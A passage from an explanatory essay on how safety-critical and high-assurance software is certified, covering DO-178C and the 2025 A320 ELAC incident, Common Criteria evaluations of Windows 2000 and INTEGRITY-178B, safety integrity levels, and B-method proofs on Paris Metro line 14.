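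The parameter b reflects the engineer's prior belief. If a is 1, the system has an even chance of surviving b + t₀ hours. For this to be a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, b has to be 999,000, so the engineer must have been almost convinced of the system's reliability before the test began.

Could a good development method justify so strong a belief? Suppose a method has been used n times and has succeeded every time.

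Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that a development method succeeds next time at (n+1)/(n+2) after n successes in a row, if engineers had no opinion of the method beforehand. Ten successes leave a chance of about 8% that the next product falls short, and it takes 98 to bring that down to 1%. "Success" means that a product actually reached the required reliability, which few developers could confirm.

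The calculation also assumes the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether an automatic landing system is similar to a system that controls the aircraft throughout the flight, and point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Combining a good method with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but they conclude the improvement is not dramatic.

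A defender of airliner software can dispute one feature of their curves, which give no weight to the possibility that the program has no dangerous fault and so will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. Littlewood later explored this possibility with John Rushby of SRI. If engineers can justify 90% confidence that a program is free of catastrophic faults, the chance of a catastrophic failure over the fleet's life is at most 10%. The one-in-a-billion limit allows the same chance for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Ninety percent confidence sounds far more attainable than a billion hours of testing, but engineers still have to justify it.

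### The service record

The record of airliners already in service is the natural place to look for that justification. Computers have controlled the A320 family's flight surfaces since 1988, over several hundred million flight hours. Across the industry, accidents that began with a software fault have been very rare. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some products turn out to be extremely reliable and that operating many copies can demonstrate this.

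If eight earlier flight-control programs each got through a whole fleet's life without a catastrophic failure, the (n+1)/(n+2) formula gives the ninth a 90% chance of doing the same, provided it is similar to them.

However, even this record is too short to measure the failure rate directly. Three hundred million hours with no catastrophic failure would give an upper bound on the rate of one in 100 million per hour, ten times the limit. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day accumulates about 22 million hours a year, so it would take 137 years to reach the three billion hours needed to bring the bound down to the limit. By then the manufacturer would have replaced the software many times, and hours flown with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one.

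Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of lost service a year until 15 January 1990. On that day a fault in recently installed software disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours.

### What manufacturers do for software instead

Regulators responded to the problem by leaving software out of the calculation. A manufacturer calculates the probability that hardware failures will combine to cause a catastrophe, much as SRI did for SIFT, and controls software faults through its development process. The main guidance for that process is DO-178C, which RTCA and EUROCAE published in 2011 and the FAA and EASA accept.

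DO-178C assigns each program a level from A to E according to the worst failure condition it could contribute to. Level A has 71 objectives, level B 69, level C 62 and level D 26, while level E has none. For level A, someone other than the developer has to check 30 of the objectives.

Many of the objectives concern traceability between requirements, code and tests, in both directions. If a reviewer finds code that no requirement calls for, the developers must explain it or remove it.

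Testers write their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. The Warsaw interlock shows how the demands increase with the level. In simplified form, its rule for releasing the ground spoilers was:

(left gear loaded AND right gear loaded) OR wheels spinning

At level C, the tests must execute every statement, and a single landing that releases the spoilers may be enough for that. At level B, the whole condition must also come out both true and false, which takes two tests. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three inputs can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough:

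| Left gear loaded | Right gear loaded | Wheels spinning | Spoilers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in the left gear, the first and third only in the right gear, and the second and fourth only in the wheels. Testers call this modified condition/decision coverage. It is good at exposing an AND that should be an OR, or an input the programmer forgot to connect. The Warsaw interlock would have passed all four tests because its weakness was in the requirement.

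DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to any of its software levels. Littlewood and Strigini quote the reason from a predecessor of the standard: "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". A safety analyst therefore can't enter "level A" in a calculation as if it meant one failure in a billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini accept the reason but object to the consequence. If a risk analysis of the whole aircraft produced the one-in-a-billion limit, the limit should cover every cause of failure, including design faults. In their view, following rules of good practice falls far short of showing that software meets the limit. They suggest designing systems so that safety doesn't depend on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let engineers assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant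 that needed better protection also had to have a separate safety system. This is harder in an aircraft, which can't shut down in mid-flight, but manufacturers do something similar when they install backup computers with separately written programs.

The process depends on putting each failure condition in the right class. Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. A single failure is allowed to cause a major condition, and Boeing let MCAS act on one sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The crews, who also faced several other warnings, lost control, and 346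 people died. The software did what its requirements specified. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out dependence on a single sensor, and Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two.

### The A320 event of 30 October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in clear weather and smooth air, when its nose dropped without a command. The drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, published by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the American safety board's records. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble.

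The suspected cause was one of the A320's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the elevators and the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. Normally ELAC 2 controls the elevators, and ELAC 1 takes over if ELAC 2 fails. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue told the FAA that flight-recorder data pointed to ELAC 2 as the cause. The BEA's notice adds that the nose probably dropped while control was switching from one ELAC to the other.

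Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In an alert to airlines, which AeroInside quotes, Airbus said it had found a vulnerability to solar flares in the ELAC B model of the computer when it ran software version L104.

The authorities acted the same day. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025), a binding order to correct an unsafe condition, required airlines to replace L104 with the older version L103+ before an affected aircraft's next flight. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The FAA issued a matching order, later published as *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). It covered 2,007 American aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change, and the FAA estimated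 three hours of labour for each. Worldwide, the alert affected about 6,000 aircraft, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the fix, according to Airbus (2025).

Minor injuries alone would fit the "major" class, which the rule allows once in 100,000 hours. But in EASA's worst-case scenario, an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft beyond what its structure can bear, which would be catastrophic.

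### How a particle can upset a flight computer

High-energy particles from the sun and deep space constantly strike the atmosphere. In a single-event upset, one particle flips a bit stored in a chip. The chip is unharmed, but the program may then use a wrong number. Computers on aircraft are more exposed than those on the ground because most of the atmosphere lies below cruising height.

Dewi Daniels, a software engineer who helped write DO-178C, describes the usual defences in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). Airliners typically use memory that detects and corrects flipped bits, but this doesn't protect the processor's own registers and cache. The main defence is therefore redundant channels that vote, as in SIFT. Software can add another layer. On the Airbus A380's landing gear system, Daniels and colleagues stored three copies of all critical data, one of them with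 every bit inverted, so that the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from the others.

Daniels suspects that upsets are quite common at cruising height and that most designs withstand them. A rough calculation supports the idea that they are common. During a solar storm on 11 November 2025, upsets in aircraft memory could reach about 60 per hour per gigabyte, according to STCE's *Single Event Upset*. Ryden and Dyer's *Expert comment* (2025) estimates that radiation at cruising height briefly rose to almost ten times its normal level in that storm. If upsets rise in proportion to radiation, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have one about every 170 hours in normal conditions. The true rate depends heavily on the type of chip, but a large fleet would probably have upsets every day.

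### What is known about the cause

Ryden and Dyer, who study space weather at the University of Surrey, were puzzled by Airbus's reference to "intense" radiation. The JetBlue flight was on 30 October, when radiation was normal for the aircraft's altitude, and the solar storm came nearly two weeks later. A particle could still have caused the event, since a single one can flip a bit even at normal radiation levels. If one did, L104 was vulnerable on ordinary days as well as during solar storms.

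In their directives, EASA and the FAA cite only Airbus's preliminary assessment that an ELAC malfunction may have contributed. Neither directive mentions radiation. The NTSB, the American safety board leading the investigation, wrote in its preliminary report of January 2026 that Airbus had identified "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor". By then, investigators had examined the ELACs at Thales, which developed them, and had sent other components to their manufacturers for testing.

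Investigators have established that the aircraft pitched down, and Airbus has said that radiation can corrupt flight-control data in computers running L104. Nobody has published evidence that a particle flipped a bit on this flight, or explained which change in L104 created the weakness.

In what he calls a guess, Daniels suggests that L104 added a function whose results the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software lacked protection such as triple copies of critical data. This would explain why an upset, which is a hardware event, became dangerous after a software update, and why returning to the older software was an acceptable remedy. But Airbus has not confirmed this, and other weaknesses in L104 could also explain the same facts.

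The NTSB does not appear to have published a finding on the cause since January. Airways Magazine's October 2026 article *How Solar Storms and Cosmic Radiation Impact Aircraft Maintenance Operations* still relies on Airbus's explanation.

If that explanation is right, neither half of the safety assessment fully covers the event. Engineers can estimate how often a bit flips, because that is a random hardware fault. Whether the flip moves the elevators depends on the software's design, for which DO-178C gives no failure rate. A change in that design can make a frequent, harmless fault dangerous without changing the hardware's measured failure rate. Returning to L103+ also avoided the risk of a hurried repair, since airlines had already flown with the older version.

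## Common Criteria certificates and the meaning of high assurance

Attackers deliberately search for inputs that trigger design faults, so a failure rate per hour means little in computer security. Evaluators therefore have no equivalent of the one-in-a-billion rule and instead grade the evidence about a product.

### The Orange Book

The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), known as the Orange Book for its cover, set an early scale for how far buyers could trust a commercial computer with classified files. It also gave manufacturers requirements to build to. The scale has four divisions, from D (lowest) to A (highest).

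In division C, users decide who may open their files. From division B upward, the system also gives every file and running program a secrecy level and enforces two rules that users can't waive. A program may read only files at or below its own level, and may write only to files at or above it. The second rule stops a malicious program that runs with a general's clearance from copying secrets into an unclassified file.

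The top class, A1, requires no security features beyond those of B3, the class below it, and mostly adds requirements for evidence. The developers must write a mathematical model of the security policy and prove that it is consistent. They must also write a formal specification of the design and show that it agrees with the model, by proof where tools exist. They must use formal methods to look for covert channels, which are ways of leaking data that bypass the file rules. A program with access to secret data might fill and empty a disk in a pattern that an unclassified program can detect.

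The developers of an A1 system only had to show informally that the code matched the specification. The system could therefore have the same gap between proof and running code that NASA's reviewers found in SIFT.

### How a product earns a certificate

The Orange Book combined features and evidence in one grade, so a manufacturer that wanted the strongest evidence also had to build all the features of class B3. In the 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries merged their separate criteria into the Common Criteria, which let developers choose features and evidence independently.

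The developer first writes a security target, which identifies the exact version of the product, the threats it should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings and the security functions it provides. Many security targets follow a protection profile, a standard set of requirements that a government or user group writes for one type of product. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, notes that profiles are optional and take a lot of work to write, and thinks they caught on less than their designers expected.

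The developer then pays an accredited laboratory to examine the product. If the laboratory finds a problem, the developer can fix it and the laboratory checks again. Validators from the national scheme monitor the work, and the scheme issues a certificate if they accept the results. The American scheme belongs to the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency (NSA) manages.

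The evaluation assurance level, or EAL, sets how much evidence the laboratory must examine. The current edition, Common Criteria (2022), defines seven levels:

| Level | Main evidence added | Attackers the product should resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests, user guidance, a search for published weaknesses | Those who rely on published weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Basic design, the developer's own test results, a vulnerability analysis | Basic |
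| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage, controls on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Complete description of interfaces, modular design, source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Design in a semi-formal notation, well-structured code | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Formal model of selected security policies, simple layered design, complete mapping from code to design | High |
| EAL7 | Formal specification and high-level design, with proof that they agree | High |

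The ratings in the last column reflect an attacker's time, skill, knowledge and equipment. Formal models become mandatory at EAL6, where the developer must also prove that the model can never reach an insecure state. Even EAL7 doesn't require a proof about the code itself, so the proof of the seL4 kernel exceeds what any certificate requires.

According to the standard, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be affordable for an existing product line. Developers who want a higher level usually have to design for it from the start.

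### Windows 2000 at EAL4+

Microsoft submitted Windows 2000 for evaluation to give customers an independent check of its security features (Microsoft, 2002). The laboratory, SAIC, finished in October 2002. The plus sign in the system's EAL4+ rating stands for one extra requirement, a systematic procedure for fixing reported flaws.

The security target followed NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which replaced the Orange Book's class C2. NSA wrote the profile for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" facing "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It excluded determined attacks by hostile, well-funded attackers. It also assumed that every connected computer was under the same management and followed the same security rules, so it did not cover an ordinary internet connection. The profile required only EAL3. Microsoft paid for a deeper examination,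 but it covered the same mild threats.

NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) covers three editions of the system, each with Service Pack 3 and one further patch, on specified Intel-type computers. The evaluators ran Microsoft's full automated test suite on five different setups, then wrote extra tests for areas they thought it covered poorly. The protection profile required Windows to test the machine it ran on, but Microsoft and the laboratory argued that the hardware was part of the product, so there was no separate machine to test. NIAP agreed "after considerable discussion".

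The best-known critic was Jonathan Shapiro, an operating-system researcher at Johns Hopkins University. He argued in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that the certificate gave buyers good reason to believe that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements. He was right about the profile, but overstated his case in writing that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. Evaluators at that level analyse part of the source code.

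In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in a Windows networking service, also present in the certified version, that failed to check the length of an input. Strictly speaking, the worm didn't contradict the certificate, because it came from computers outside the single well-managed network that NSA had assumed. But an ordinary user inside such a network could have exploited the same flaw, and NIAP had warned that users might try to exceed their authority, so the evaluation had arguably missed a weakness that mattered even under its own assumptions.

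### INTEGRITY-178B at EAL6+

Green Hills Software built the separation kernel INTEGRITY-178B for aircraft. The number in its name refers to DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. A separation kernel is a small operating system that divides one computer into partitions and lets them exchange data only through channels that the system designer set up in advance. This allows secret and unclassified programs to share a processor. INTEGRITY-178B has no file system or user accounts.

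NSA's June 2007 profile for separation kernels assumes much more dangerous attackers than the Windows profile does. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) lists threats that include a malicious program in one partition trying to read another partition's data, use up the processor's time or signal through a covert channel. The threats also include tampering during delivery and errors deliberately planted in the design.

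The examination was correspondingly deeper. Green Hills had automated tests for every instruction and branch in the code, and the laboratory ran all the tests and read their source code. Engineers at Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, proved that a mathematical model of the kernel keeps the partitions separate, and reviewers compared the model with the code by hand. An NSA team then attacked the kernel with its own tools and found that it could resist an attacker with high attack potential.

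These results apply to one version of the kernel on one circuit board with one type of PowerPC processor. They also depend on the board being physically protected and on a trained, trusted person configuring the partitions. The kernel can reduce the capacity of its remaining covert channels to any chosen level, with some loss of speed. But customers who needed a guaranteed numerical limit had to contract Green Hills for further analysis.

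Even the label "EAL6+" needs care. NIAP wrote in 2008 that the kernel technically satisfied no EAL, because NSA's profile had replaced many of the standard requirements with its own. The kernel met the profile's own grade, "High Robustness". Yet NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) for a later version gives the assurance level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness", and Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview* uses the same label. The label is reasonable shorthand for how closely people examined the kernel, but a buyer who compares the kernel with another EAL6 product is comparing products evaluated against different requirements.

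In July 2009 NIAP extended the first certificate to a processor board for the Joint Strike Fighter, now the F-35, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*. NSA withdrew the profile two years later. The kernel has a good record. In Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), a Green Hills director stated that nobody had ever reported a flaw in it to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. This is weaker evidence than it would be for Windows, because few outsiders can obtain the kernel to attack it.

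### What the level measures

An EAL doesn't show that a program meets a customer's needs. Shapiro gives the example of a customer who needs a program that always paints the screen black. A developer offers one that very reliably paints it red, with an accurate EAL4 certificate to prove it.

INTEGRITY-178B would fail the Windows profile at every level, because that profile requires user accounts and the kernel has none. A Windows 2000 certificate at EAL7, under the same profile, would still have depended on the assumption that the network was friendly. The level describes how deeply evaluators examined the claims in the security target. How useful those claims are depends on the threats, assumptions and product version written there, so a buyer has to read them to interpret the level.

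The Orange Book had already warned that a product's rating did not approve it for any particular use, and that whoever installed the complete system still had to assess it in its surroundings.

### Cost, delay and frozen versions

High-assurance products have often failed for lack of customers. In the 1980s a Digital Equipment Corporation team led by Steven Lipner built a security kernel for VAX computers, aiming for the Orange Book's class A1. The kernel could run several operating systems at once, each at a different secrecy level. Digital cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few sales, although customers were already trying it out and the evaluation was still under way.

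Weak demand also left evaluators without instructions. Shapiro (2002) complained in *Windows 2000 declared secure* that NSA saw no need to publish guidelines for evaluations at the higher levels because nobody was asking for them. The common evaluation method stopped at EAL4, so the laboratory that examined INTEGRITY-178B had to devise much of the method it used. That evaluation was already under way when Green Hills Software (2005) announced it in August 2005, and it ended three years later.

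By the time Windows 2000 received its certificate, it had been on sale for more than two and a half years, and its successor, Windows XP, had been on sale for a year. Microsoft's *Overview* of the certification attributes the delay to "stringent and lengthy testing requirements". Shapiro thought much of the effort went into paperwork. He compared an EAL4 evaluation to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the documents are there but never checks the numbers.

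A certificate also covers only the version that the laboratory examined. Microsoft released a patch for the Blaster flaw in July 2003. Installing it made a computer safer but took it out of the certified configuration. SYSGO, a German competitor of Green Hills, raised a similar objection to INTEGRITY-178B in Aviation Today. As far as SYSGO knew, nobody had maintained the certificates since 2011, so the certified versions would still contain any flaw discovered since then. Green Hills accepted this as "technically correct" but called it irrelevant, because the company gives customers up-to-date evidence for newer versions. Without a certificate for those versions, customers have to judge the evidence themselves or find someone who can.

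Defenders of the system mostly blame people who misread certificates. Jarvis argues that these readers often overstate how much an EAL shows about a product's security. The 2003 Redmond Channel Partner column *Windows and Common Criteria* called the certified Windows "securable", meaning that a competent administrator could make it secure. Shapiro's own article contains a better defence. He could show exactly what the Windows certificate left out because NSA had published the profile, and few uncertified products come with such a clear statement of their limits.

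### High assurance since 2011

NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* explains why the agency withdrew the separation-kernel profile. Existing evaluations had run into problems with keeping certificates current, and with cost and complexity on large commercial platforms. According to Aviation Today, NSA still considered separation kernels a sound design choice, but it would no longer support certifying operating systems by themselves. It wanted the case for assurance to cover a whole system in its setting.

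NIAP stopped basing its evaluations on EALs and now uses protection profiles with prescribed tests. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead*, a vendor's blog post, attributes the change to developers who drew a narrow boundary around the part of the product under evaluation, then advertised the level without mentioning the boundary. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria formally adopts a rule called exact conformance, under which an evaluation may not go beyond the profile it claims to follow. This makes certificates easier to compare, but developers get no credit for stronger evidence than the profile requires.

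European governments kept the assurance levels. A European profile for separation kernels by Furgel and Saftig (2016), in *Multiple Independent Levels of Security*, requires at least EAL5 with additions. Since February 2025 the European Union has run its own Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, which issues certificates at two grades, "substantial" and "high". The grade depends on how thorough the vulnerability analysis was, and "high" requires at least the analysis required for EAL4. A product can therefore be graded "high" without the formal model that EAL6 requires. EUCC certificates last for up to five years, and their holders must monitor and handle vulnerabilities during that time, which partly addresses the complaint about frozen versions.

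EAL7 certificates remain rare. The 2022 standard describes the level as practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits extensive formal analysis. Examples include a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction, from the Dutch company Fox-IT, and ProvenCore, a small operating system from the French company Prove & Run.

Some certificates cover products that contain machine learning. Apple's iPhone certificates, for example, include face unlocking, which relies on neural networks. The requirements limit how often the phone may accept the wrong person, and the evidence is measured error rates rather than an analysis of the network's internals. No neural network appears to have a certificate at EAL6 or EAL7. At those levels the developer must map the whole implementation to a design and keep its internals as simple as possible, and nobody knows how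 to do that for millions of learned numbers. A certified separation kernel could confine a network to its own partition and stop it from altering other programs' memory, but the network's answers could still be wrong.

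## Paris Metro line 14 and safety integrity levels

Safety integrity levels (SILs), unlike Common Criteria levels, include failure rates, although hardly anyone has measured software against those rates. SILs come from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. In the previous decade, many engineers still preferred hardwired relays for safety work, partly because a software fault could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered it (Lundteigen, *Functional Safety*, 2026).

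### The four levels

A SIL applies to a safety function, such as stopping a train before a red signal. Engineers estimate the risk without the function, decide how much risk is acceptable, and choose the level that closes the gap. If the function works continuously or often, the level limits how frequently it may fail dangerously:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit in words |
|---|---|---|
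| SIL 4 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 | 1 in 100 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 | 1 in a million hours |
| SIL 1 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | 1 in 100,000 hours |

SIL 3 and SIL 4 functions have to be ultra-reliable with respect to dangerous failures. A train braking for no reason is not a dangerous failure, so it doesn't count against that requirement.

The limit applies to all the equipment that performs the function, so engineers add up the dangerous failure rates of the parts, as a Schneider Electric customer guide explains. If a speed sensor, a computer and a brake valve fail dangerously 3, 1 and 4 times in 100 million hours, the function fails dangerously 8 times in that period, which is SIL 3. Each part alone would be at SIL 3 or close to SIL 4.

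The standard does not allow anyone to claim a failure rate below one in a billion per hour for a single system. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, describes this as about the best that complex systems can currently achieve. Aviation authorities set the same figure as the maximum for a catastrophic failure condition, so a SIL 4 function may fail up to ten times as often as aviation allows for such a condition.

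### Numbers for hardware, methods for software

European railways apply the levels through their own standards, published by the standards body CENELEC. EN 50128 long covered signalling software. In November 2023, CENELEC replaced it and a separate standard for software on trains with EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023). The new standard has five grades, from "basic integrity" up to SIL 4, according to MathWorks' *Railway Systems*. Software built to the older standards still counts as compliant.

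For hardware, engineers calculate the rate of random failures and compare it with the table. As with airliner software, they leave design faults out of the calculation and control them through the way they work. EN 50128 lists techniques for each stage of development and grades them by SIL. Formal methods, for example, are "recommended" at SIL 1 and 2 and "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4, and a team must justify omitting a highly recommended technique.

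IEC goes further than RTCA and EUROCAE do for airliners by letting a developer who has met every requirement claim that the function achieves its target failure rate. It allows this even though it accepts that nobody can generally quantify the probability of failures from design faults. *Software SILs*, in SCSC Newsletter, argues that there is no technical basis for linking the recommended techniques to a failure rate, and that any link could hold only on average. EN 50128 gives some support to this criticism, because it prescribes the same measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although their permitted failure rates differ by a factor of ten.

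There is little evidence that stricter safety levels produce better code. German and Mooney analysed avionics programs in 2001 and found no significant difference in defect rates between DO-178B levels A and B. Those two levels require nearly the same work, so the result is weak evidence about levels further apart. The programming language seemed to matter more. They found one defect per 6 to 60 lines of C, compared with one per 250 lines of SPARK, a restricted language designed for formal proof. They judged that about 1% of the defects affected safety.

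### Estimating the rate from service

Railways now have enough SIL 4 equipment in service to attempt a direct estimate of its accident rate. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019) counted about 710 million operating hours for European train-control units and four types of signal interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting routes. He knew of no accident that the equipment had caused, but assumed one to be cautious, which gave a rate of 1.4 accidents per billion hours. The stricter 95% bound, 3/T, where T is the total operating hours, gives about 4 per billion hours.

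That is not enough to show SIL 4, because the table limits dangerous failures, and most of those harm nobody. A signal that wrongly shows green causes no accident if no train is near. If one dangerous failure in ten led to an accident, the same record would only show, with 95% confidence, that dangerous failures occur fewer than about 4 times in 100 million hours, and that limit is too high for SIL 4. Short had first-hand accounts of three unsafe failures, one of them during testing before the equipment entered service. Railways and suppliers collect records that could narrow the estimate, but they rarely publish them.

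### How the B method works

The Paris transport operator RATP had learned the value of proof from SACEM, a speed-control system for a busy suburban line. Engineers wrote its formal specification only after the software existed. Their proofs exposed about twenty errors in design and code, and the system entered service a year late. Matra Transport International, the supplier for RATP's first driverless metro line, therefore used the B method, which the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial had devised. In this method, engineers write the specification, the program and the proofs together.

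Consider software that controls a train's doors. The engineer starts with an abstract machine, which is a set of variables together with the only operations that may change them. This one has two variables, *moving* and *open*, which are both false at the start. Its invariant, a condition that must hold at all times, is

NOT (moving AND open)

The machine has four operations:

- Open the doors: IF NOT moving THEN open := TRUE
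- Close the doors: open := FALSE
- Depart: IF NOT open THEN moving := TRUE
- Stop: moving := FALSE

A tool then generates proof obligations, which are statements that a person or a program has to prove. The obligation for each operation is that if the invariant holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards. Opening the doors meets this obligation because the operation changes nothing if the train is moving, and if the train isn't moving, *open* becomes true while *moving* stays false. If the engineer had forgotten the IF, the obligation would be false for a moving train with closed doors. It couldn't be proved, and the engineer would find the mistake before anyone had run the program.

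The next step is refinement, which replaces the abstract variables with more realistic ones. The engineer might replace *moving* with a speed in centimetres per second and *open* with the positions of twelve doors. The engineer then links the two versions with the condition that *moving* is true exactly when the speed is not zero, and *open* is true exactly when at least one door is not closed. The new obligations require every step of the detailed version to match a step that the abstract version allows. If a programmer writes "IF speed < 5" to tolerate a noisy sensor, the detailed version would open the doors at 3 centimetres per second. The abstract version does not allow this, so the proof fails.

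After enough refinements, the model contains only the kinds of instructions found in an ordinary program, and a translator turns it into code. If the translator is correct, the code inherits the invariant from the abstract machine. SRI had planned a similar chain of descriptions for SIFT.

An invariant like this one forbids bad states without requiring anything useful to happen. A train that never opens its doors satisfies it perfectly.

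### Line 14

Line 14 opened in October 1998. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) reports that its safety-critical software took about 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. The tools generated 27,800 proof obligations. Abrial's *Formal Methods* (2007) reports that 8.1% of the proofs, about 2,250, needed human guidance and took roughly seven person-months. The tools proved the rest automatically.

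Matra dropped unit tests, in which programmers check each small piece of code separately, because the proofs already covered every input to each piece. It kept tests of the complete software and trials on the track. Neither these tests nor the first years of service revealed any bugs in the proved software. The software was still at version 1.0 in 2007 with no known bug, according to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems*, a paper from ClearSy, a French company that develops software with B.

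This is an unusually good record for a program of that size, though the people reporting it build and sell such systems. It can't confirm a SIL 4 failure rate. Nine years are at most about 80,000 hours, which by the 3/T rule gives an upper bound of about 4 failures in 100,000 hours. Counting the computers on each train separately would lower the bound, but not by the factor of nearly 4,000 that SIL 4 requires. An assessor also couldn't have graded the original work against EN 50128, because CENELEC didn't publish that standard until 2001. Short argues that such standards mostly wrote down what good signalling engineers were already doing.

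Siemens, which took over Matra's metro business, used the same process for the airport shuttle at Roissy, north of Paris. *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project*, its slides on the work, reports that the shuttle's software was also developed without unit tests. The program was nearly twice as long, at 158,000 lines of Ada, and required 43,610 proofs. Abrial reports that only 3.3% of the proofs needed human guidance and that this took less than five person-months.

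### What the metro proofs left open

In the door example, the program gets the train's speed only from a sensor. If the wheels lock and slide on a wet rail, a sensor that counts their turns reads zero, and the program may open the doors of a moving train. The proofs all remain valid because they concern the stored speed, not the real one. Engineers have to account for sliding wheels in the requirements or use a different sensor.

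Metro software also relies on data about the track, such as where the switches are and how the sections connect. For the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, Siemens had proved the control software with B, but the proofs assumed about 300 properties of the network that somebody had to check separately. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues report in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* that the usual prover ran out of memory on about 80 of them. Checking by hand took about a person-month and found some faults. Their tool, ProB, found the same faults in minutes. A metro has to repeat these checks whenever its track changes, even if the software stays the same.

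Matra applied the B method only to code that runs in sequence without interruption, and left timing and the underlying system software to other methods. The proofs assumed that the processor worked. The method also needs usable requirements, and Abrial complains that industrial requirement documents are usually almost nonexistent or far too wordy, and that somebody has to rewrite them before modelling can begin.

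### Faults found by proof and by testing

The line 14 papers don't show whether proof finds faults more cheaply than testing does. SHOLIS, a British naval project of the 1990s, kept the records needed to tell. Its system checks wind and ship-motion readings against the limits for a given helicopter and sounds an alarm when takeoff or landing is unsafe. The system's most critical software was SIL 4 under a British defence standard, not IEC 61508.

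*The Value of Verification* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 1999) describes two rounds of proof. The engineers first wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and proved about 150 statements about it, mostly by hand, in about 500 pages. They then wrote the program in SPARK and proved about 9,000 statements about the code, 6,800 of them automatically. The proofs about the code covered the critical functions and showed that no part of the program could crash from errors such as division by zero. The project took 19 person-years.

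| Activity | Share of all faults found | Share of all effort | Faults (%) per 1% of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Tests of the whole system | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Proof of the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Unit tests | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |

For the same effort, proving the specification found ten times as many faults as unit testing, partly because it was the first check in the project, when the easy faults were still there. Code proof also did better than unit testing, but the order of the checks doesn't explain that result, because much of the unit testing came before code proof.

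King and colleagues had not analysed how serious the faults were, but their first impressions somewhat favour testing. Code proof mostly found crashes that would happen only in very unlikely circumstances. Unit tests found several faults that could have shown up in normal use, including errors in two small but critical calculations. The proof tools could not reason precisely about rounding, so they would have missed those errors. But code proof also revealed a path through the program that broke a safety invariant. Once the developers understood it, one of them put the real system into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons.

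Some of the most significant faults from the first round were places where the specification was consistent but didn't describe the behaviour the engineers had intended. The engineers noticed these faults because they had to understand each formula well enough to prove something about it, not because a theorem exposed them. An automatic prover would not have detected them, so the more proofs a team automates, the more it needs another way to check its specification. Many of the faults that survived until the system tests also came from the requirements.

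The engineers proved only selected safety properties at the top of the program, because the formulas there grew too large. The device drivers at the bottom had no formal specification. The compiler's optimiser had a bug, so the team switched the optimiser off. SHOLIS only advises people, so proving that the program raises an alarm does not guarantee that anyone on a noisy flight deck hears it.

### Proof in place of tests for aircraft

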